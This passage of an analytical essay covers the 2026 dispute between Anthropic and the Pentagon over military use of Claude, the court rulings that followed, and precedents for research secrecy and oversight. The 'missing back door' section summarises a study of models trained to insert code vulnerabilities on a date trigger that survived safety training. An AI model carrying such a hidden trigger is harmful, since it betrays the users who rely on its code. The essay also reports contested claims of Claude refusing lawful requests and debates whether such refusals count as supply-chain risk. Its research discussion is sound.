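From 4 December to 4 March, Amodei exchanged emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake might cause. On surveillance, he argued that the law was out of date and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He told Michael that the limits were based on knowledge of how the models fail, not on a wish to second-guess the military. He also offered several times to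 help the department move to another supplier.

Meanwhile, the dispute was becoming public. In January Amodei published an essay calling for firm limits on the abuse of AI within democracies, and on 12 February he discussed the subject with *The New York Times*. Hegseth issued his order on "any lawful use" in January and said the department would not use models that "won't allow you to fight wars".

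Hegseth and Amodei met on 24 February. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, later gave an account of the meeting that the government did not dispute. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop the department, its partners and other agencies from working with it.

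Alternatively, he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. That 1950 law lets the President require companies to put defence orders first. No court has decided whether it can be used to remove the usage limits on an AI model. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because invoking the Act would imply that Claude was essential, while a designation would imply that it was too risky to use.

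On 26 February Amodei announced that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree to the Pentagon's terms. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation.

### The ban

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, 73 minutes before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments that depended on it. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and barred anyone who did business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even if unrelated to defence. Both men accused the company of trying to "strong-arm" the military.

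Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. Amodei dismissed the agreement's safety provisions as "safety theater" in a message to his staff, which *The Information* published a few days later. The Treasury, the State Department and other agencies quickly began removing Claude.

Michael gave the department's reasons afterwards in a four-page memo dated 2 March. He objected that Anthropic wanted to restrict the military beyond what the law required, had demanded an "approval role" in operations, and had grown hostile in the press. He added that the company's leaders had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation.

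Two of these complaints looked weaker in court. According to Michael, the "approval role" complaint came from a meeting on 4 December, where Anthropic said the department would have to call in real time for an exception to one of the company's bans. The judge found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any part in operational decisions beyond its usage policy. The questioning turned out to be a remark an unnamed Anthropic executive had made to a software vendor. Michael identified no attempt to stop the operation, and Amodei had already told the department that Anthropic did not object to it.

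On 3 March Hegseth made the designation formal under two procurement laws. Arab News reported that this was the first time the government had publicly applied the label to an American company. The next day Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here," but they did not reach a deal.

Hegseth's order required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude to the military for up to six months during the phase-out. It is less clear whether forces fighting in Iran used it. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports the military's statement that humans made the final decisions, but "advanced AI tools" could mean Claude, another company's model or several systems.

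More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation. One partner switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. Anthropic made this estimate as a party to the lawsuit, and an early injunction prevented it from being tested.

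### What the California court decided

On 9 March Anthropic sued in San Francisco over one designation and in the federal appeals court in Washington over the other. Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, blocked the government's measures on 26 March. She wrote that if the department was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude" (quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*). Michael called the ruling "a disgrace" and said it contained dozens of factual errors. The government appealed, and the two sides later agreed to pause that appeal until the Washington court ruled.

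Lin gave her final judgment on 27 August, mostly in Anthropic's favor. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its speech. To prove this, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government could still win by proving that it would have done the same without the speech.

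The government argued that Anthropic's refusal would have led to the same risk assessment even if the company had said nothing in public. Lin was not persuaded. The department had worked under the restrictions for two years, the private talks had stayed polite, and nobody had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute reached the press. Michael's memo also listed Anthropic's conduct in the press among the reasons the company's risk had increased.

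Lin also held that the government should have told Anthropic its reasons and let it respond before damaging its reputation and shutting it out of federal contracts. She found that the designation also failed under the law in her case, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. She did not think an openly stated contract term came close to posing that risk. Hegseth had not explained why milder measures would not be enough, and the government conceded that no statute authorised his ban on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic.

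Anthropic lost on some points. Lin rejected its claim that the President had violated the separation of powers, as well as some claims against agencies that had taken no final action. She did not rule on whether Claude was safe enough for autonomous weapons. The Pentagon also remained free to choose another supplier, and MeriTalk reports that Michael had said in June that the transition was about two-thirds complete.

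Lin's ruling protected what Anthropic said about its limits, in private as well as in public, but gave it no right to a contract on its own terms. The department could lawfully stop buying Claude because it disliked those terms. It broke the law by going much further than that in response to Anthropic's criticism.

### The missing back door

Michael's memo warned that Anthropic might disable Claude, or change its behaviour, during a military operation. Lin found nothing to support this. Two senior Anthropic employees stated in sworn declarations that the company has no access to a deployed model and that the model does not change by itself, and the government stopped defending the memo's claim. The department had also audited its Anthropic software for malicious changes and did not claim to have found any.

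Government lawyers then argued that Anthropic might plant a hidden flaw in a future version of Claude. Lin answered that many software suppliers could attempt this, and that the government had not shown that the department's tests of each new version were inadequate.

The evidence about hidden flaws is thinner than the evidence about access. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues, many of them at Anthropic, trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when told it was 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove this behaviour, and a customer who never tried the second date would probably have missed it. There is no sign that anyone did this to Claude Gov. Any laboratory's model could have such a flaw, so the experiment is a much better argument for testing all models more thoroughly than for banning Anthropic alone.

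In the California case, Anthropic defeated the accusation of sabotage partly by proving that it could not have intervened.

### The Washington court disagrees

The Washington case concerned the other law, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. On 8 April the appeals court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage military procurement "during an active military conflict", as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

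The court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September. The law behind the designation covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that the majority counted training Claude not to perform certain tasks as manipulation in this sense. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas as saying that the test depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions and said it had "no quarrel" with the conclusions of the California case.

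| | California judgment, 27 August | Washington judgment, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who can create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Is bad intent necessary? | Yes | No |
| Did the government retaliate for speech? | Yes | No, it acted because Anthropic refused the contract terms |
| Result | Blocks the designation and the wider ban | Lets the Pentagon remove Claude and bar contractors from using it in Pentagon work |

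The judges also described Claude's restrictions differently. Lin emphasised the limits in Anthropic's contract, while Katsas stressed that the company "encodes restrictions into Claude". Both descriptions can be correct, because Claude Gov was trained to refuse some requests and also had a usage policy.

PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) reports that the case record shows Claude refusing requests about threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages describing violence. This detail needs checking against the record, because the article is an opinion piece and muddles which judge wrote the majority opinion. If it is right, the department's worry that Claude might refuse a lawful task had some basis in experience.

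Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, did not think "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" was a supply-chain risk under the law, as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. Her objection matters beyond this case because almost every commercial model has some trained refusals, which still work on a classified network. If a refusal can count as manipulation, a laboratory that wants government work has a reason to train fewer refusals. The Secretary must still find that an exclusion is necessary for national security, but judges are likely to defer to him on that.

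On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing, arguing that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). Supporters of the request included Leon Panetta, a former CIA director (Foretek (2026), in *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). On 18 November, the government asked the full court to deny it, saying the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

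The court had not announced a decision by 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until the court does so, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and out of the work contractors do for it, but other agencies may use Claude.

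### Exit and voice

*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, describes two ways people can respond when an organisation's conduct gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and try to change it, which he called voice. A complaint usually carries more weight if the person making it could leave. Hirschman wrote mostly about customers and members, but a supplier has the same two options.

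Amodei argued for limits on the Pentagon's use of Claude for three months and said throughout that Anthropic was willing to leave. How much pressure this put on the Pentagon depended on how hard Claude was to replace. Suppose the forbidden uses are worth U to the Pentagon, and it would lose L if Anthropic left. If it can only accept the limits or switch suppliers, it should accept them when L is greater than U. Amodei's offer to help with a switch was considerate towards the troops who relied on Claude, but it lowered L and so weakened his position.

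L was not trivial, because Anthropic had a head start on classified networks and a newcomer could wait a long time for clearance. In June the department still had about a third of the transition to finish. The size of L may explain why Hegseth considered compelling Anthropic and why Michael was still sending drafts on 4 March. But OpenAI was ready to sign on the day of the deadline, and the Pentagon could expect L to fall every month as other models reached its networks.

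Hegseth also had more than those two choices. The Defense Production Act might have prevented Anthropic from leaving, and the designation made leaving far more expensive than losing the contract, which was worth at most $100 million a year. A loss of even $2 billion would be twenty times that. Hirschman saw that when an organisation punishes exit severely, people may be afraid even to threaten it. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment.

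Anthropic achieved its narrower aim of not agreeing to the two uses, but the Pentagon still bought AI from others on broader terms. The refusal may have affected those terms slightly, because OpenAI tightened its surveillance clause within days, amid public criticism.

Publicity brought Anthropic allies, including OpenAI and Google employees who filed a brief supporting it against the Pentagon, their own companies' customer, but by Lin's account it also brought the punishment. She thought the record plausibly showed that the government would have quietly made a deal once it had made an example of the company. The Washington judges saw the refusal itself as the cause, so on their view silence would not have protected Anthropic. Even in their April order, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), they called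 the refusal the impetus for the designation.

### If the negotiation had been secret

Secrecy might at first have made Anthropic harder to replace, because only companies with the right clearances can compete for classified work, and few laboratories had them in 2025. But Anthropic would have had trouble judging its bargaining strength, because it might not have known which rivals the Pentagon was vetting or how much the armed forces depended on Claude.

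Anthropic's rivals would also have known less if the negotiation had been secret. OpenAI's leaders knew what Anthropic had refused when they negotiated their own terms, and their staff and customers could ask them about it. In a secret negotiation, an official could tell each laboratory that all the others had agreed, and none could easily check. Hegseth made a similar claim about other vendors on 24 February. Under secrecy, such a claim might lead laboratories to accept terms they would have refused together.

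In a secret dispute, Anthropic would have lost the advantages of publicity. It might have escaped punishment if Lin was right about the motive, because officials would have had no public criticism to answer. But if the government had punished it anyway, the company would have struggled to prove why. Lin relied on posts by Trump and Hegseth, the timing of news reports, and an administrative record the government had filed publicly in full. The law at issue in her case allows the department to limit disclosure, and the precedents she cited require it to share only unclassified material before making such a designation.

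The government could also have acted against the company's clearance. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a federal personnel board could not review the substance of a decision to deny a clearance, and courts have generally been reluctant to review such decisions since. A laboratory that lost its clearance after a secret argument might never learn whether the argument was the reason.

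Had the dispute been secret, Anthropic could still have left, but only as Rotblat left Los Alamos, without telling colleagues why. Leaving quietly lets people follow their conscience but gives nobody else a reason to reconsider. The employees and former officials who supported Anthropic in court could not have done so without knowing about the dispute.

The Pentagon needs to keep its operations secret, but its general contract terms reveal little about them. Hegseth published his "any lawful use" order without revealing a military plan, so a dispute over such terms can usually take place in public, even when the work itself must stay secret.

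### Whether developers should limit military use

The government's best argument is about accountability. Voters can remove a president who misuses force, and Congress can cut off funding, but neither can remove Amodei. Todd Blanche, the acting Attorney General, wrote after the April ruling that operational control belongs to the Commander-in-Chief and the department, "not a tech company", MeriTalk reports. If each supplier could add its own rules, the armed forces would fight under a mixture of company policies that nobody had voted for.

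A restriction could also lead to deaths. A ship facing a swarm of drones may have only seconds to respond, too little time for a human to approve each shot or for an officer to phone a supplier. Thayer (2026), writing in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* for a think tank close to the administration, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a supplier of critical technology keeping control over lawful military uses, because commanders then cannot be certain what the supplier will do.

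This worry applies more to trained refusals than to Anthropic's contract terms, which could not have stopped a system during a battle. Accountability is also weaker for secret programmes because voters cannot punish a use of AI they never hear about. The argument therefore depends on whether Congress and the courts can find out about it.

Anthropic's case is strongest on autonomous weapons. Whether Claude can choose targets reliably is a question of technical safety, and Anthropic's engineers know from training and testing how Claude fails. The Pentagon knows things that Anthropic doesn't, including the results of its own tests on realistic tasks, so Anthropic's view should not automatically settle the matter. But the Pentagon should answer a warning from the people who built the system with evidence, not a deadline. If the objection is about today's reliability, Anthropic should also be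 able to say what test results would change its mind.

On surveillance, the developer's expertise counts for less. Anthropic knows that Claude can combine scattered records into a detailed picture of someone's life and might gather more than its user wanted. But whether the government may do this to Americans is mainly a question for legislators. Amodei argues that they have not caught up with the technology. That is a reasonable ground for declining to help until they do, particularly since a surveillance system may be hard to dismantle once agencies rely on it. The argument is weaker if it is used to override legislators who have considered the practice and allowed it.

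Laboratory founders also have commercial interests. Michael accused Anthropic of using the negotiations for public relations, and a reputation for principle can attract customers and staff. The company risked much more revenue than the contract was worth, which suggests that it was sincere. But sincerity does not give a founder a mandate, and another founder might refuse for worse reasons, such as getting a higher price or pleasing a foreign investor.

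When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in February 2026, the Pentagon could turn to OpenAI the same day. Anthropic's refusal therefore didn't decide for the country whether its armed forces would have AI, and it did little to change how they would use it. A refusal has the most power when nobody else can supply the technology, but it then also most resembles a veto by someone nobody elected.

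## Rules that can be fixed before secrecy begins

By the time Anthropic defended its limits on military use, the Pentagon already had Claude on its classified networks and another supplier ready to sign. Founders usually have more bargaining power earlier, while the research is still open or the customer still needs the product. They can use that power to seek limits on what the state may keep secret or how it may use the technology. These limits work only if someone can enforce them later, and classification shuts out many of the people who could.

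### NSDD-189 and open research

In the early 1980s, according to Physics Today, US officials used export controls and a 1981 amendment to the Atomic Energy Act to keep dozens of unclassified papers out of conferences that foreigners attended. Several professional societies protested, and President Reagan responded on 21 September 1985 with National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). The directive, published as the White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), covers federally funded "fundamental research", meaning basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, but not proprietary research or industrial development.

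The directive keeps the results of fundamental research unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control, the agency must classify the work. It can't impose a milder restriction unless a statute allows it. The agency must also decide before it awards the grant or contract whether to classify the work, so founders learn the terms while they can still turn the money down.

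That protection can end during a grant, because agencies must also periodically review existing grants for possible classification. A physicist could accept an open grant and find the project classified two years later. The directive would then no longer protect the project, and it offers no appeal. It is also only a presidential policy, so a later president could withdraw it without asking Congress.

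NSDD-189 is still in force. Mondaq's *Fundamental Research, National Security, And The Quiet Shift Facing Universities*, written by lawyers in 2026, calls it "still-current", and COGR, an association of research universities, reported in 2025 that the Pentagon had reaffirmed it. Under American export rules, which follow the same idea, researchers generally need no licence to share technology from fundamental research with foreign colleagues if they intend to publish it and haven't accepted secrecy restrictions. A university that lets a sponsor block publication can therefore lose the exemption.

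The newer measures mostly restrict whom researchers may work with, not what they may publish. The 2025 defence authorisation act barred Pentagon funding for universities that do fundamental research with listed foreign entities, and the 2026 act extended the limits, according to AAU, another university association. AIP's *The Week of July 13, 2026* (2026) reports that the National Science Foundation (NSF) plans a similar ban for its grants from fiscal year 2027.

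The government went a little further in August 2026, when the White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) promised to protect sensitive research without unduly slowing innovation. The strategy also calls for automated security vetting of research proposals and continuous monitoring of federally supported projects, according to Nextgov's *White House S&T strategy calls for new approaches to safeguard US research* (2026). Monitoring could alert an official to a sensitive result in time to classify it, though it doesn't stop anyone from publishing.

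An AI company gets little from NSDD-189 because it funds most of its research privately and keeps much of it proprietary. The directive is more useful to a university group working on AI with a federal grant.

### The Progressive case

In 1979 the freelance writer Howard Morland wrote an article for *The Progressive*, a political magazine, explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. He had no security clearance and had pieced the design together from public sources and interviews. The government asked a federal court in Wisconsin to stop publication, arguing that the article's information was restricted data regardless of how Morland had obtained it.

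Judge Robert Warren agreed in March 1979. He reasoned that wrongly silencing the magazine would damage free speech, but wrongly letting it publish might contribute to a nuclear war that destroyed everything, including free speech. In September a newspaper in Madison printed a letter containing much of the same information. The government then dropped the case, and *The Progressive* ran the article. No higher court reviewed Warren's reasoning, and Mark and Scher point out that his decision doesn't bind other courts.

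Founders who have signed a secrecy agreement are in a much weaker position than Morland. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book on the fall of Saigon without submitting it for the review he had agreed to. In 1980 the Supreme Court made him hand over his earnings from the book, although the government had not claimed that it contained classified information. A laboratory that wants someone free to speak about its open research therefore has a reason to leave some senior scientists without clearances.

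### Which AI secrets the First Amendment might protect

Mark and Scher predict that courts would treat the classification of AI research as a prior restraint. This applies most clearly to academic work, and they think courts would probably protect commercial research too, though perhaps less strongly. They also expect courts to treat a training algorithm differently from a finished model, because engineers write, read and discuss algorithms, while a model's weights are instructions to a machine.

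The closest precedent concerns encryption. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student, wanted to publish an encryption program without the export licence that the government required. A panel of the federal appeals court in California ruled for him in 1999. It treated source code, which programmers read, as protected speech, but didn't extend this to object code, which computers run. The court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules before the court could decide, so the ruling never became binding precedent.

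If later judges reason the same way, the government could restrict the release of a model more easily than the publication of a paper explaining how to train one. Mark and Scher think a licensing system for models could survive a challenge if it had clear standards, prompt decisions and review by judges, and if the government had to justify each refusal. To block a paper, the government would have to meet a much harder test, showing that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage.

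In September 2025, Mark and Scher doubted that the government could meet that test, partly because no AI system had yet demonstrated its destructive potential. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face gives officials better evidence that AI agents can do harm, but it doesn't show that publishing a particular paper would surely cause a disaster.

Classifying a document does not by itself stop its publication. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to block *The New York Times* from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. Prosecuting someone after a leak may expose more secrets at trial, so agencies often prefer administrative penalties, which can ruin the career of a scientist with a clearance but barely affect an outsider.

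These constitutional limits apply when the government forces secrecy on unwilling people. They help much less when a founder accepts secrecy in a contract.

### The cryptographers' compromise, 1977–82

In the late 1970s, university researchers were inventing encryption methods good enough to worry the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982), a case study for a National Academy of Sciences panel, describes how the two sides reached a settlement.

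In 1977 an NSA employee, apparently acting on his own initiative, warned an engineering society that some papers at its upcoming symposium might break export law. The society held the symposium anyway. Professor Martin Hellman recalls in SciLogs' *The Professor vs. the NSA* that, on the advice of Stanford's lawyers, he presented his students' work himself while they stood silently beside him.

That October the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device invented by one of its professors, George Davida. Six months later the patent office sent Davida a secrecy order, with a penalty of two years in prison and a $10,000 fine if he disclosed the principles of his invention. The office gave no reason or end date, and did not say whether he could appeal. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler. According to an NSA history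 quoted in Schneier on Security's *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021), the agency's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, decided in the scrambler case to "err on the side of national security".

Both sets of inventors protested, and the press reported their stories. The government withdrew Davida's order in June 1978. The Seattle engineers got help from a senator and went to the journal *Science*, and the government lifted their order on 11 October. Reason's *Data Privacy* quotes the NSA's explanation that the dangers were "less severe than originally perceived". Publicity seems to have achieved more than any formal procedure, but the inventors could use it only because they could complain without describing how their devices worked.

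In 1977 the NSF agreed to let the NSA review proposals on cryptography, but it would not accept objections without reasons. In 1980 the NSA objected to proposals from Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two of the inventors of the RSA encryption method, and suggested that they contact the NSA about funding instead. The NSF kept the decision for itself and approved Adleman's grant that December. The grant required him to offer any potentially classifiable results for review and wait up to 60 days before publishing them.

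MIT, where Rivest worked, rejected the same wording because it conflicted with the institute's policy. MIT already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment, and considered a further duty unnecessary. Because MIT had not yet taken the money, it could keep refusing until the two sides negotiated new wording. Rivest got his grant in September 1981.

Meanwhile, a study group of mathematicians, computer scientists and university administrators, together with the NSA's general counsel, was looking for a general solution. It considered requiring researchers to submit every cryptography paper to the NSA before publication, but rejected this, partly because its members had neither sought nor received clearances for the task and so could not judge how much secrecy was necessary. Instead it proposed a voluntary system. Authors would send papers to the NSA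 and a journal at the same time, and the NSA would explain any objection as far as it could. An author who disagreed could go to a five-member committee, with two members chosen by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser, but would be free to ignore the result.

Davida cast the only dissenting vote. He feared that a voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one and doubted that anyone could separate basic research from knowledge useful in actual codes.

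By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers and found security problems in only two, both of which the authors and the agency resolved to everyone's satisfaction. The compromise therefore kept nearly all the submitted research open while giving the NSA an early look at it. We don't know how many authors never submitted their papers or how many avoided sensitive subjects. The NSA was not fully satisfied with the compromise, because a "blockbuster" paper could slip through while the journal and the agency were both reviewing it.

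Copying this system for AI would be hard. Cryptography then had a few dozen researchers publishing fewer than 100 papers a year, and the NSA had the expertise to assess them. AI researchers publish tens of thousands of papers a year. A review limited to the most sensitive findings of a few laboratories might be manageable, but it would need an agency that understood AI as well as the NSA understood codes. The main protection in the voluntary procedure was the author's freedom to publish anyway, so nobody could enforce the procedure once the state had classified a paper.

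### Contracts, charters and trusts

Limits on use have to still apply after the product leaves its makers. The main instruments differ in whom they bind and who could still enforce them.

| Limit on use | Who must obey it | If the government changes supplier | Who could enforce it in classified work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract term | The government and one company | The limit lapses unless the new contract repeats it | The company, if it learns of a breach |
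| Charter or trust | The company and its directors | The new supplier follows its own rules | Trustees, shareholders or state officials, usually without access to the secret work |
| Presidential directive | Federal agencies | The limit still applies | The President and agency officials |
| Statute | Federal agencies | The limit still applies | Congress, inspectors general and sometimes courts |

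Founders can ask for a contractual right to approve any use the contract doesn't mention, which would give them some residual control. A company charter can make it harder for investors or a new chief executive to abandon the founders' limits, but it gives the company no authority over its customer.

Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and hold a special class of shares that lets them elect directors, including, over time, a majority of the board. A large enough supermajority of the other shareholders can change the Trust's rules without the trustees' consent. The Trust can help a chief executive who wants to refuse a contract, or replace directors who accept a bad one, but it cannot recall a model from a classified network or inspect what it does there.

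By contrast, under the structure OpenAI adopted in October 2025, a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of the for-profit company. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safety measures and stop the release of a model. OpenAI also made commitments about this structure to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who therefore have some power to enforce it.

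The committee would have the most influence before OpenAI delivered a model to the Pentagon. Afterwards, its members could examine failures on secret tasks only if they had clearances and a need to know. Paul Nakasone, who has served on the committee, once headed the NSA, but that gives him no automatic right to see a current programme. The state attorneys general have no general right to federal secrets either.

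Both companies are public benefit corporations, so their directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a minimum stake can sue directors for failing to balance the two, so an engineer who thinks a secret contract betrays the company's purpose generally cannot sue.

### Statutes on military AI

A contract binds only the parties that sign it. When the Pentagon replaced Claude, it was no longer bound by Anthropic's two bans, because the other laboratories had negotiated their own terms. A law against the same uses would have applied to every supplier and to any model the government built for itself.

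Contract limits become weaker as the number of suppliers grows. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) puts the number of suppliers for the Pentagon's classified networks at eight. If each had a 90 percent chance of refusing a certain use and decided independently, the chance that all eight would refuse would be 0.9⁸, or about 43 percent, so the Pentagon would probably find a willing supplier. Real companies watch one another, so their decisions would not be independent, but a customer still needs only one of them to agree.

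A presidential directive also covers every supplier, but a president can change it alone. President Trump issued an executive order on AI security on 2 June 2026 and a national security memorandum four days later, according to *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026). In January 2025 he had told officials to end his predecessor's measures for regulating advanced AI, and his successor could order an end to these directives too.

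Congress has sometimes limited weapons research by law. In 1993 it barred the government from research and development that could lead to a new nuclear weapon with a yield below five kilotons. The ban applied to all the weapons laboratories and lasted through a change of president. When the Bush administration wanted to explore such weapons, it had to ask Congress to repeal the ban, which Congress did in 2003 after a public debate.

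Another 2003 law had a less complete effect. After a public outcry, Congress ended funding for Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon project to search huge collections of personal data for signs of terrorism. The law made an exception for certain foreign-intelligence tools described in a classified annex, so outsiders could not see how much it allowed. Journalists later reported that parts of the work had continued under other names at a research office linked to the NSA.

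Congress has so far mostly asked for information about military AI. The defence authorisation act for 2024 requires the Pentagon to tell Congress when it changes its directive on autonomous weapons, and the 2025 act requires yearly reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029. The 2025 act also declares a policy of keeping humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. On procurement, the 2026 act requires the Pentagon to set up a team to assess the AI models it uses. None of these provisions bans lethal autonomous weapons.

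Senator Elissa Slotkin proposed firmer limits in March 2026. As introduced, her AI Guardrails Act would stop the Pentagon from using autonomous weapons to kill without human authorisation, using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, or letting AI launch a nuclear weapon. The bill will become law only if both houses pass it and the President signs it, or Congress overrides his veto. Supporters could also try to add its provisions to the annual defence authorisation act.

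An older gap in surveillance law lets agencies buy personal data that they would otherwise need a court order to obtain. In April 2024 the House passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have banned such purchases, but the Senate did not take it up before that Congress ended. Such a rule would cover purchased data no matter which company's model analysed it.

A clear statute can be hard to enforce when the work is secret. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the lawyers, journalists and human rights groups who brought it could not show that the government was certain to intercept their communications. The information they needed was secret. Congress can avoid part of this problem by requiring reports to its committees, or by forbidding agencies to spend money on a banned use. General AI laws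 often don't help, because they exclude defence. The European Union's AI Act, for example, exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

### Rivals and premature rules

Open research can help an opponent, as the 1940 decision to withhold the graphite measurement suggests. After a 1955 international conference on atomic energy, the physicists Frederick Seitz and Eugene Wigner warned that the United States would find it very hard to stay ahead if the Soviet Union learned everything the Americans knew and shared little in return.

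*Some Adverse Impacts of Classification* gives the opposing evidence. Classifying basic research may delay a rival only briefly, because scientists in several countries often make the same discovery within months of each other. Secrecy also slows the country that imposes it. The American lead in microwave electronics and computing reportedly grew after the government decided in 1946 to release its wartime research in those fields.

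The committee that advised on declassifying the Manhattan Project's research in 1945 thought close control might make sense if war was likely within five or ten years, but would weaken the country "disastrously" over perhaps twenty. By the same reasoning, an official who expects AI to decide a conflict within three years has a better case for secrecy than one who expects a long competition. A founder negotiating over publication should therefore ask how long the secrecy is meant to last and have the answer written into the contract.

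People who write rules early can also misjudge the technology. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge pointed out that people can easily control a technology while it is new but don't yet know what harm it will do, and that by the time they know, it has become hard to change. Congress wrote the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 on the assumption of a government monopoly, and had to rewrite it eight years later so that private companies could build nuclear power stations. A ban on autonomous weapons based on the failures of today's models might similarly forbid a future ship-defence system that works better than a human crew.

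Legislators can reduce this risk by regulating an action instead of a type of software. A rule that a person must approve any attack on people, for instance, doesn't depend on how the model works. They can also give a law an expiry date, so that Congress has to look at the technology again. But by then, the founders who asked for the limit may no longer have anything the government needs.

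## Oversight inside a secret AI programme

Congress can forbid a use of AI, but once the work is secret, only people with access to it can find out whether anyone is breaking the rule. In cleared review, people who have that access but do not answer to the programme's managers examine the work. The United States has several kinds of cleared review, most of which it created for weapons and intelligence work long before it bought AI models. They would probably be tested hardest if the government gathered AI development into one secret project.

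### From a proposed AGI project to the Super Intelligence Force

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. It proposed giving AI, cloud and data-centre companies long-term federal contracts and priority in buying equipment. The recommendation did not cover who would judge whether the resulting system was safe.

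The government has not announced such a project. The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, sounds similar, but its stated aim is faster discovery in fields such as energy and materials, not AGI. The order compares the mission's urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. Under it, the Energy Department connects the supercomputers and data of its national laboratories and trains AI models for scientific research. Some of this work may well be classified, since three of the laboratories design or engineer nuclear weapons and the order applies classification rules to the computing platform.

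Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026 ("super intelligence" is his preferred term for AI). Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* reports that it will not work as a research laboratory. According to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, its charter is to review AI risks and how companies report breaches and other incidents, and to recommend improvements under existing legal powers.

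According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the force adopted that charter on 15 October, so its 120 days run until mid-February 2027. At the same meeting, members commissioned a report on AI risks from the President's science advisers but did not discuss new laws or rules.

Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon, is one of the force's vice chairs. Stan reports that Michael will build the system through which laboratories warn the government about hacks, jailbreaks and similar problems. A laboratory would therefore report its failures to a system run by an official of one of its largest potential customers. Michael's job gives him a good reason to want the warnings, but a laboratory hoping for a contract may hesitate to send them.

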